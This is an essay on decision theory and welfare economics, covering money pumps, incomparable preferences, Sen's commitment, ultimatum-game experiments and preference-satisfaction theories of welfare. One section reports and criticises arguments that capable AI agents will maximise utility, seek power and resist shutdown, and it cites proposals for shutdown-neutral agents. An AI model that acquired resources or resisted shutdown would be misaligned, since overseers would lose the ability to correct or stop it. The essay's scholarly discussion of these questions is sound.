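The collector who preferred stamp A to B, B to C and C to A lost three pence by trading in a circle, but he could have avoided this by thinking ahead. Gustafsson (2022) works through such a case in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the collector has A and knows that a dealer will offer him C, then B, then A again for a penny. He knows he would accept the last trade, so if he accepts the second he will end up with A and a penny less. He would rather have C, so he takes C and refuses B, having paid nothing.

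Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dealer first offers to let the collector keep A and go home for a penny. If he refuses, the dealer offers B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dealer offers C. The collector knows that at the last step he would swap A for C. At the second step he would therefore take B, which he prefers to C. So at the start he is choosing between B and A less a penny. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays, although he could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

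For the argument to work, the collector must prefer A to B by enough to pay some small sum for it. He must know all the offers in advance, since losing money to a better-informed dealer need not be irrational. He must also trust himself to choose rationally later, and at each step he must compare only the options still open. Gustafsson calls this last premise Decision-Tree Separability, and philosophers who defend "resolute" choice reject it. If the collector planned to refuse every offer and stuck to the plan, he would keep both A and his penny, but he would have to turn down C at the end despite preferring it to A.

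The argument also depends on how we describe the outcomes. The collector might object to paying for a stamp he already owns, and so rank "A less a penny, when I could have kept it free" below B. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he argues that caring about this one is irrational. He may well be right, but his argument that a circular ranking is irrational then depends on a judgement about the content of preferences.

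### Goods without a common scale

The graduate who couldn't choose between law and the clarinet, even with an extra £500 on the lawyer's salary, has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. The argument for permitting such gaps is that some goods may have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone with no view about which is better hasn't contradicted herself. Many decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

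One can represent the graduate's preferences with several utility functions. Law might score 6 and music 5 on a function that gives more weight to security, while law scores 4 and music 7 on one that gives more weight to art. She prefers one career to the other only if both functions rank it higher. An extra £500 might add 0.1 to law's score on each function, but the functions would still disagree, so she would still prefer neither career.

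Gustafsson argues that gaps in a person's preferences can cost them money too. Suppose a law firm offers the graduate a job with a £500 bonus, and she can swap this offer for a choice between an orchestra place and the same job without the bonus. She doesn't prefer the original offer to the orchestra place, so she may give it up. She doesn't prefer the orchestra place to the job without the bonus either, so she may take that job. She would then have lost £500 and gained nothing in return.

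In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The graduate would then take the orchestra place. Thornley argues that this policy protects people with gaps from every such trap without making them act against their preferences, provided their strict preferences are transitive, they know the offers, and they think ahead.

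Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because the original offer, once gone, is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence the graduate. He thinks her first step is the mistake, and he designs a longer series of offers to exploit people who avoid it. But the usual complaint about sunk costs is that people lose more by dwelling on them, and the graduate loses nothing by remembering her bonus. Thornley seems to have the better argument on whether gaps in preferences must make people worse off.

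### Must capable artificial agents satisfy the axioms?

Some AI researchers have used these results to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility, because it would avoid such strategies. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, and notes that its proponents often go on to predict that such agents will acquire resources and resist being shut down.

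Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give conditions under which a utility function exists and don't deal with losses. The complete class theorem in statistics does concern such losing strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness. Critics have answered that a money pump can establish completeness, after which the complete class theorem applies, but this argument works only if agents don't adopt a policy like Thornley's.

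In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree with Thornley and add the practical objection that, for many utility functions, computing fully consistent choices would take impossibly long, so even a very capable system would have to approximate them. Naudé expects AI systems to resemble the rational agent of economic theory more than people do, but thinks expected utility theory suits them only in narrow applications.

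A weaker prediction may still hold, because developers have reasons to train out inconsistencies that cause losses, and researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' choices are. But training against losses would not necessarily remove gaps in a model's preferences that cause no losses.

Even if someone proved that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms, we would know little about what those systems will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even a system that does nothing maximises a utility function, such as one that ranks doing nothing highest. Researchers have shown that maximisers of many utility functions with no time limit would seek power, but applying this result to a system requires assuming that its goals are of that kind. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that neither seek nor avoid being shut down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would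 extend the idea to other changes in an agent's task, though they say it is still unclear how to build such gaps into large systems.

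## Which motives economists put into preferences

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have £10 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. An economist who knows only that both players rank outcomes consistently can't predict what will happen, because a responder who accepts a penny and one who refuses anything under £4 both have consistent rankings. The textbook prediction is that the responder will accept a penny and that the proposer, expecting this, will offer no more. Economists have to assume, to make this prediction, that both players want as much money as possible, care about nothing else in the game and expect the same of each other.

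Less dramatic predictions need such assumptions too. Someone who forecasts that higher pay will attract nurses assumes that nurses care about pay and that the rise won't spoil something else they like about the job.

### Smith's spectator and Edgeworth's egoist

Smith opened *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by observing that even a selfish man has "some principles in his nature, which interest him in the fortune of others". He called the main one sympathy. It meant sharing another person's feelings, joy as well as sorrow, by imagining oneself in that person's place. He thought people also judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed bystander, whom he called the impartial spectator, would see it.

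Hume had used a scratched finger to argue that reason doesn't set our ends, and Smith used the loss of a finger to show that sympathy isn't our only motive for caring about others. Smith wrote that a European who was going to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, yet would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China, because his sympathy for distant strangers is weak. But the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting them die to save his finger. Smith's explanation was that he sees himself as an impartial spectator would, as only one person among many.

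In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote that we get our dinner because the baker looks after his own interest, not because he is benevolent. This explains why a baker sells bread to strangers, but he could still have other motives at home or in church.

Edgeworth made a much broader claim in 1881. His first principle of economics was that self-interest alone moves people, though he didn't think it was literally true. He described the actual man of his century as "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", and thought the principle fitted commerce and war best. He suggested a formula for this impurity, in which a person maximises his own utility plus a fraction λ of somebody else's. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the money he gets, and λ is 1/2. Someone free to divide £10 as he likes would then give away £2, whereas he would keep it all if λ were zero.

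### One set of tastes for everybody

Economists who take preferences as given usually stop explaining behavior when they reach a difference in tastes, and leave the rest to psychologists. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists should never stop there. They took the title to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. On this view, if two people behave differently, economists should look for a difference in prices, incomes or skills.

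They distinguished what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household combines goods with time and skill to produce things such as health or the appreciation of music, and only these enter its utility function. Each has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time needed to produce a little more of it.

A person may listen to more classical music the more she hears. Alfred Marshall, whose textbook dominated English economics around 1900, thought that her taste for it had grown stronger. Stigler and Becker answered that she had become better at listening. If an hour of her time is worth £10, and as a beginner she needs two hours to get as much from the music as she later gets in one, practice lowers the price of a unit of appreciation from £20 to £10, and so she consumes more of it. Her listening time rises from six hours a week to eight if she goes from three units to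 eight, but falls to five hours if she goes only to five units.

Heroin works the other way round, because using it makes the user worse at producing euphoria. Suppose a dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5, so the price of euphoria doubles. If he cuts back only from 10 units to 8, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. His tastes are the same, but he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker concluded that a strong need for euphoria whatever its price causes the growing use, not that the growing use causes the need. They added that someone who foresees all this and still takes heroin is better off than if somebody had stopped him.

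They explained habit by the cost of making decisions. Suppose finding the cheapest supplier of a £10 item costs £9 in time and trouble, and that supplier's price then rises by 50p with each purchase. A shopper who searches every time pays £19 per item. One who searches once every six purchases pays £12.75 on average, the lowest average possible. It is therefore sensible to go back to the same shop out of habit. On this account, old people change their ways less than young people because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

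Their treatment of advertising is less convincing. They argued that an advertisement leaves the consumer's tastes unchanged but makes her believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product yields more of something she already wants, which lowers the price of that thing as she sees it. If an advertisement persuades her that a necklace brings social distinction, for example, she will pay more for the necklace. This neatly keeps tastes constant, but if her belief is false, the actual price of distinction hasn't fallen, and she pays more without getting any more of it.

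It is hard to say what could count against the general proposal. Stigler and Becker admitted that it can't be directly proved, and asked economists to judge it by whether it produced more useful explanations than its rivals. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a later article with the same title as their paper, objects that a person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that she has always wanted refreshment and has become more skilled at getting it from vanilla. But the only evidence of that skill is her switch to vanilla, so the reply can't be refuted and explains nothing.

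Particular applications of the theory can fail, though. Becker and his colleagues later tested a version of it on American cigarette sales. It predicts that a smoker who foresees her addiction will smoke less now if cigarettes will cost more later, and the data seemed to show this. But in 2004, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to other goods, and milk came out as addictive. The original result may still be right, but the test would probably have supported it even if it were wrong.

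Evidence also counts against the claim that people have similar preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a field experiment designed around Stigler and Becker's framework, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) randomly changed some people's opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. People differed considerably on these measures at any one time. A defender of the claim could attribute this to skills acquired through different upbringings, and an experiment cannot rule that out because it cannot equalise everyone's past.

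The proposal is good as advice to keep looking for a price before blaming tastes. But economists still have to make claims about motives. Stigler and Becker themselves had to assume that everybody wants distinction before they could explain fashion. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes the general problem that economists find tastes intractable, even though tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

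### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Stigler and Becker asked why people with the same motives behave differently. In *Rational fools*, published the same year, Sen started from Edgeworth's first principle and asked whether economists attributed the right motives to people. He used "sympathy" more narrowly than Smith, for cases where concern for others affects a person's own welfare. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), was torture. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it makes you feel no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is what Sen called commitment.

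Ben, who cycles to work for the sake of the children on his route, could be acting from sympathy or from commitment. If he cycles because the sight of them coughing upsets him, his motive is sympathy, and he could get the same relief by driving along a different road. If he cycles because he thinks it wrong to fill their lungs with exhaust, his motive is commitment, and a different road would help only if it had no children on it. Sen's main point was that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

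Sen also told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy had wanted the other to have the large apple, out of sympathy, he would have no reason to be annoyed. Sen thought his annoyance showed that he would have acted from commitment. The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubts this, according to Peacock's study of Sen's work. The first boy may follow a rule of manners that whoever picks first takes the smaller piece, and be cross that the other boy broke it. Whether following such a rule counts as commitment depends on whether the first boy would rather have had the large apple.

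Sen later separated three assumptions that economists tend to make together. The first is that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself has, the second that her only goal is her own welfare, and the third that each of her choices serves her own goals. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* explains that sympathy violates only the first. Commitment can violate the other two without violating the first, because a person may follow a rule even when this works against her goals.

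The third is the controversial one. Hausman and many economists would say that if Ben cares about clean air, then clean air is one of his goals, and he prefers cycling all things considered. If a person's preferences already take account of her duties, she can't rank one option first after weighing her commitments and then choose another because of those commitments.

Economists can usually make this work by redescribing the options, but the descriptions may become complicated. Suppose a woman refuses to lie even when her lie would stop two other people from lying. The economist has to say that she wants to minimise "lies told by me" rather than "lies told", because her lie would reduce the total. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers in this way to the person who acts, and Peacock argues that Sen's commitments are connected with such reasons.

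A more serious worry is that a theory that can count any motive as a preference is empty. Sen had already objected that if people are egoists by definition, calling them egoists reveals little about their motives. Calling commitment a preference is harmless if the economist means only that people do what they rank highest. It is a mistake if she also treats the ranking as a measure of welfare, or if she adds the commitment only after seeing what the person did. To avoid the second mistake, she has to say in advance how strong the motive is and what other choices it should affect.

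Sen's own proposal, in *Rational fools*, was to replace the single ordering of preferences with metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. A smoker may have one ranking that puts a cigarette first and another that puts going without first. She acts on the first, but would rather be someone who acted on the second. An economist who sees only her purchases would not know this, although it may explain why she pays for a course to help her quit. AIER's *What preferences do you want?* makes a similar point about ordinary life, that people sometimes work on "what we want to want".

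Sen used metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings, to explain cooperation. Two prisoners who both want a short sentence will each get a shorter one if both act as if they cared about each other. Peacock notes that Sen's description of acting on such an "as-if" ranking closely resembles Sen's later account of people who set their own goals aside. A metaranking can show that a prisoner thinks it better to act this way, but not that he will, because people often fail to live up to the ranking they admire.

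### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

Researchers have run the ultimatum game hundreds of times with university students. The most common offer is half, the average is between 40 and 45 per cent, and responders refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time. They will refuse low shares even when the sum is as large as $400. In the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, the most common gift is nothing and the average is usually 20 to 30 per cent. Fear of refusal therefore explains only part of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

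Students resemble one another, so these results could reflect their culture more than human nature. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. The 564 pairs of players divided sums worth at least a day's local wage, without learning who their partners were.

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to well over half in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Refusal rates also varied widely. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of a fifth or less. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half gave the responder 30 per cent or less. The Au and the Gnau of New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as readily as low ones.

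No society had both proposers and responders who behaved as the textbook predicts. Responders did in about half of the societies, accepting whatever they were offered, but proposers did not. The proposers might still have been selfish and only afraid of refusal, so Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer was higher than this in every group for which they could make the estimate. Some of the excess may be caution, since a proposer who dislikes risk will offer a little more to make refusal less likely.

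Offers were more generous in societies where people traded more in markets, and where they depended more on cooperating outside the family. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. Fifteen societies are too few to show that markets make people generous, and the causation may run the other way if fair-minded peoples find it easier to start trading.

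Low offers don't show that the Machiguenga are selfish either. Henrich argues elsewhere that the game measures how people treat anonymous strangers when cash is involved. A man who keeps most of the money may be planning to share it with his relatives. In a society built on kinship, he might think it odd to give it to someone he will never identify.

### A formula for fairness

Edgeworth's λ can explain generous offers, but not refusals. A responder who puts some positive weight on each player's money would never prefer nothing for both to £2 for herself and £8 for the proposer. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, suggested that some people dislike inequality itself. In a game with two players, the utility of player i is

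Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is her money and xⱼ the other player's. The number α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never greater than α, and that it lies between 0 and 1, so that nobody burns a pound just to be less far ahead. A purely selfish person has zero for both.

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. The responder would be 6 behind, so accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so her utility is zero. She therefore refuses if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, she refuses any offer below 10α/(1 + 2α), which is always less than 5, however much she minds being behind.

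The formula also accounts for the players who turned down 3 dollars out of 10 and then asked for 2.50 out of 5. It assigns them 3 − 4α for the first division and 2.50 for the second, so anyone whose α is above 1/8 prefers the second.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion can also explain why the same people seem fair in one setting and selfish in another. When several proposers compete and one responder accepts the highest offer, a proposer who insists on an equal split loses to a rival. He gets nothing and the outcome is still unequal, so he has reason to outbid the rival even if he cares about fairness. In experiments, this competition drives offers up to nearly the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that the rules of the game determine whether fair-minded or selfish people have more influence on the result.

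The formula makes definite predictions, and some of them are wrong. It implies that nobody refuses an offer of more than half, but some of the Au and the Gnau did. It also implies that in the dictator game people with β below 1/2 give nothing and people with β above 1/2 give half, although many people give something in between. The formula also leaves out intentions. In 2003, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let proposers choose between an 8–2 split and one alternative. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders refused the 2, compared with only 9 per cent when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. The 8–2 offer was the same both times, so responders must have been reacting partly to what the proposer could have done.

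To predict how a group will behave, an economist also needs to know what share of people have each value of α. Fehr and Schmidt drew on earlier ultimatum games to choose the following shares.

| Dislike of being behind (α) | Assumed share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 |

On these figures, 70 per cent of people refuse an offer of 2, whereas half of students typically do. In 2010, Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that the ultimatum data were compatible with many other distributions, and that Fehr and Schmidt had exaggerated how well their model predicted other games. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge and defended the model as a simple approximation that does well across many experiments. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann tested it more directly in 2011 by having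 the same people play four different games. The model predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well, but a person's α and β in one game poorly predicted what that person did in the others. This suggests that α and β summarise how groups behave in certain games better than they describe lasting traits of individuals.

### A fine in Haifa

If people bring different concerns to different situations, a change in the rules may change which concerns they act on. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived after closing time, which forced a teacher to stay late. For the first four weeks, they only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for being more than 10 minutes late. For comparison, parents paid 1,400 shekels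 a month per child, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled while the fine was in place and stayed high after it ended. If parents disliked paying and nothing else had changed, the fine should have reduced lateness.

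Many writers cite the study as proof that money drives out morality. On this reading, parents had thought of the teacher as a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini gave another explanation that doesn't require morality. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the manager might have expelled the child. When the manager introduced a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse was coming. That also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents remembered what they had learned about the manager. The moral explanation also has to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

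Gneezy and Rustichini said that they could not decide between the two explanations. The fine may have changed what parents believed or how they saw their obligations, and either change would produce the same counts of late arrivals. In a later survey experiment, people who imagined themselves in a similar situation said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. People may respond differently to a real fine, but the Haifa result is probably not a general law. A large enough fine would presumably have reduced lateness there too.

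### Identity

In 2000, George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed a way to put such norms into a utility function. In their model, a person's utility depends on what she does, what others do, and her identity, or sense of self. Her identity depends on the social categories she belongs to, such as woman or soldier, and on how people in each category are supposed to behave. Someone who goes against these expectations loses utility, and other members of the category who see it may too.

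Suppose a man can earn £480 a week in a warehouse or £520 as a nurse, and is otherwise indifferent between the jobs. If he thinks of nursing as women's work and would give up £60 a week to avoid the discomfort, he chooses the warehouse. If attitudes change and he would give up only £30, he becomes a nurse, though neither wage has changed. The model can also explain why men in a traditionally male workplace put effort into harassing a woman who joins it, which makes no sense if they care only about pay. If her presence threatens their idea of themselves as men, they may harass her to restore it.

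An economist could invent an identity to fit any behaviour, so the theory needs evidence about identities that is independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In 2014, Alain Cohn, Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with a payment for each winning toss. Those first asked about their jobs reported winning 58 per cent of their tosses, and those first asked about their leisure reported winning 52 per cent. This suggested that thinking of oneself as a banker encouraged cheating. But in 2019, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the study at banks in other parts of the world and found no clear effect. Either the effect depends on the culture of a particular bank or the first result was luck.

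### Wants formed by markets and institutions

Samuel Bowles, an economist who worked with Henrich, argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions influence what people come to want, as well as setting prices. Some of this influence is immediate. In Haifa, for example, a fine may have changed how people saw the situation. Some is slower, because people learn from their daily work what sort of behaviour succeeds and pass it on to their children. Bowles drew on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that parents who make their own decisions at work tend to value independence in their children, while parents in closely supervised jobs put more weight on obedience.

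Comparisons of this kind don't show whether the job or the attitude came first, since independent people may look for independent jobs. The division of Germany is better evidence because few people chose which side of the border they lived on. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2007 that, after reunification, people from the former East were much more likely than people from the West to think that the state should provide for the sick, the old and the unemployed. This was partly because they were poorer and stood to gain from such a state, but a difference remained after allowing for income. The gap was shrinking at a rate that would close it in 20 to 40 years.

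Stigler and Becker could say that East Germans had the same ultimate wants as everyone else, but had learned to satisfy them in a different system. Their theory is attractive because economists can use basic tastes to compare systems if everyone's are the same under every system. If Bowles is right, economists lack that common standard.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its centre to cars. Now, 70 per cent of residents want to keep driving there. If the council closed it, people would get used to walking, shops would open for pedestrians, and in three years 70 per cent would want to keep the cars out. The closure goes against what most residents want now, but it would lead most of them to prefer a centre without cars. The council can't decide by waiting to see whether residents are content, because most of them will be content either way.

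The residents formed their present preferences in a town that earlier councils had built for cars. Judging by those preferences seems more democratic, but there is no obvious reason to treat that history as decisive. Judging by later preferences has a worse consequence, because a government could then justify nearly any policy by making people like it. It could even teach the poor to expect less. Similarly, a company whose software recommends videos could claim success by changing its users' tastes to match the videos it has.

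The difficulty disappears in some cases. If residents would prefer cleaner air both before and after the change, the council can count cleaner air in favour of the policy without deciding which set of preferences has authority. It might also ask people who have lived under both arrangements, or ask residents which set of preferences they would rather have. That last question is about Sen's ranking of rankings, which may give an answer where the rankings conflict. But a person's view of which preferences are worth having also depends on where she grew up, and someone who has driven everywhere since she was seventeen may find it hard to see why anyone would wish to prefer walking.

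## Whether satisfying preferences makes people better off

A council that plans its town centre by asking what residents prefer assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Philosophers call this the preference satisfaction theory of welfare. On this theory, a person ranks states of the world, including ones she will never experience. If she ranks A above B, then A is better for her than B because she ranks it higher. Economists usually add that her choices reveal her ranking, so an observer can learn what is good for her by watching what she does.

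In preference satisfaction theories of welfare, a preference counts as satisfied when the preferred state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). If a woman wants a faithful husband and hers is deceiving her, she is worse off on these theories even if she never finds out. The theories can therefore explain why someone who wants to write a novel would refuse Nozick's experience machine.

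The theory appeals to economists because, under it, what is good for people depends on their own preferences. A monk and a nightclub owner want nearly opposite things, and an economist can hold that both are doing well without deciding which life is better. Preference satisfaction also seems easier to measure than pleasure, since shops record what their customers bought and what they were willing to pay.

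### False beliefs, sacrifices and strangers

The man who drank poison because he thought it was water got the glass he preferred and was worse off for it. A defender of the theory can answer that the drink frustrated his much weightier preferences to go on living and to see his daughter that evening. This is a good answer, but it makes welfare harder to measure, because an economist has to know why he wanted the drink.

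Self-sacrifice is harder to explain. Suppose Ella gives a kidney to a colleague. She expects months of pain and some risk to her health, and she thinks donating will leave her worse off, but all things considered she prefers to do it. If welfare is the satisfaction of all her preferences, the operation makes her better off, and no well-informed person can knowingly sacrifice her own good.

The philosopher Mark Overvold, who pressed this objection around 1980, suggested counting only her preferences for things that could not happen unless she existed. Her wish that the colleague recover would then not count, since he could recover even if she did not exist. But her wish to be the person who saves him would count, and it is odd that her welfare should depend on which of these wishes she has.

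In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that you once meet a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel sorry for him and strongly want him to be cured. Much later, when you have forgotten the meeting, he is cured, and you never hear of it. Your preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. Parfit considers limiting the theory to preferences about one's own life. That excludes your preference about the stranger, but it is not always clear which preferences are about one's own life. A father's wish to have brought up his children well is about his own life, yet whether it is satisfied depends partly on what happens to them after he has lost touch.

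Parfit also imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and does no other harm. The user wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and Parfit would supply the doses free for life. If each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare, we should accept, since we would have a strong desire satisfied every day, but most of us would decline. Parfit thought a better version of the theory would consult a person's preferences about her life as a whole, and few people prefer a life of that kind. His answer resembles Sen's use of a ranking of rankings, and it means that economists can't measure welfare just by counting satisfied wants.

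### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude from such failures that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences. They still defend economists who use preferences to measure welfare. The height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature as long as the glass is intact, even though the height isn't the temperature itself. Similarly, they argue, preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

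This explains why an economist might trust Ella's choice of shoes as a sign of what is good for her but not her decision to give away a kidney. It also limits what the counterexamples prove. A preference for a stranger's recovery doesn't discredit the preferences people act on when they rent a flat, just as failing in boiling water doesn't make a thermometer useless for taking a child's temperature.

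Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks the defence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. These are different standards. Suppose patients who choose between two treatments pick the one that is better for them 6 times out of 10, while their doctors would pick it 8 times out of 10. The patients' preferences are then evidence, because they are right more often than chance, but someone concerned only with the patients' welfare would ask the doctors.

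To find such figures, a researcher needs some other way to tell which treatment was better. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* explains that officials may want to stay agnostic about what welfare is, which is partly why Hausman's view appeals to them. But an official with no view about welfare can't check whether preferences track it. Checking is easier where plausible theories of welfare agree. Nearly all of them count chronic pain as bad, so researchers can ask whether people tend to choose what spares them pain. They have no comparable way to check whether someone who gives up a well-paid job to live near her parents is better off.

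### Who does the laundering

Other philosophers keep the theory but count only some preferences. Fumagalli defends a version on which a person is better off when she gets what she prefers on the basis of accurate information and careful judgement. He rejects a more demanding version based on what she would prefer if she knew everything relevant and could reason without limit. Writers on the subject call preferences corrected in ways like these "laundered", a word the political theorist Robert Goodin used in 1986.

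Suppose a man enjoys sweet, cheap sherry. If he knew everything about wine, he would prefer a dry sherry that now tastes like varnish to him, but giving him a bottle of it would do him no good. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking instead what the fully informed man would want for his actual, ignorant self, which is presumably the sweet sherry. If the informed man chooses it because his ignorant self would enjoy it, enjoyment seems to explain why the sherry is good for him. If he chooses it by applying the true theory of welfare, the account no longer helps explain what welfare is, as Sarch warned in a remark that Fumagalli cites.

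Fumagalli's version avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to know everything. He accepts that how much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice. Doctors already use a similarly flexible standard when they ask for consent. But somebody still has to decide when a preference is informed enough to count, and the person's own ranking can't settle that.

In 1982, Harsanyi proposed removing two kinds of preference. He set aside what people want because of factual errors, careless reasoning or a disturbed state of mind, and called the remainder their true preferences. This correction is supposed to show what is good for a person. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even though satisfying them may be good for the person who holds them, as when a man gloats over a rival's bankruptcy. He did so on moral grounds, because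 he thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others and can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. Fumagalli notes that some philosophers resist mixing the question of what is good for a person with the question of which preferences should count morally, and that Bernheim denies that economists have any special expertise in the moral question.

Applying Harsanyi's rule also requires someone to recognise envy. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much a person minds having less than somebody else. A responder who refuses £2 out of £10 because she envies the proposer may have the same α as one who thinks the offer is unjust. Harsanyi's rule would exclude the first responder's preference and presumably keep the second's. An economist who sees only the refusals can't tell the two apart, so he can't apply the rule without relying on his own opinion of what counts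 as a fair offer.

In practice, the analyst or the government that employs him decides what to remove from people's preferences. Giving people the facts and some time to revise their own answers is less intrusive. This works for mistakes they would be glad to have pointed out, but it won't remove malice, because a malicious person doesn't want to give it up.

### Choices that depend on how someone asks

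Defenders of informed preferences have assumed that correcting a person's errors would leave a definite ranking. Behavioural economists, who study how people actually decide, have found results that make this doubtful. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a large American company that had changed how new employees joined its pension plan. Employees had to sign up until April 1998, when the company began enrolling them automatically at 3 per cent of their pay unless they opted out. They could join, leave or change their contribution under either procedure, but 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change were saving in the plan, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after. Most of the people enrolled automatically also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the fund the company had picked, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before.

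If the two groups were otherwise alike, the enrolment procedure determined whether about 37 in every 100 employees saved. They may have wanted to save but kept putting off the form, taken the company's default as advice, or had no settled preference. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues later found that when a company required new employees to say yes or no, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. This suggests that many who hadn't joined were procrastinating, though it doesn't show that 3 per cent was the right amount for them to save.

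In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Students who had first received the mug, and could sell it back, typically valued it at $7.12. Both groups had the same options, to go home with the mug or with money. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that even if we call the difference irrational, we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

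Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, show how their standard for judging welfare by choices can avoid that question. They separate the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner doesn't regard as relevant. These would include a default and whether she is choosing or selling. One object is better for her only if she never chooses the other over it, whatever the ancillary conditions. The table applies this to an imaginary student who has both of the typical valuations.

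| Alternative to the mug | When she is choosing | When she is selling | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | takes the mug | keeps the mug | the mug |
| $5 | takes the money | keeps the mug | undecided |
| $10 | takes the money | sells the mug | the money |

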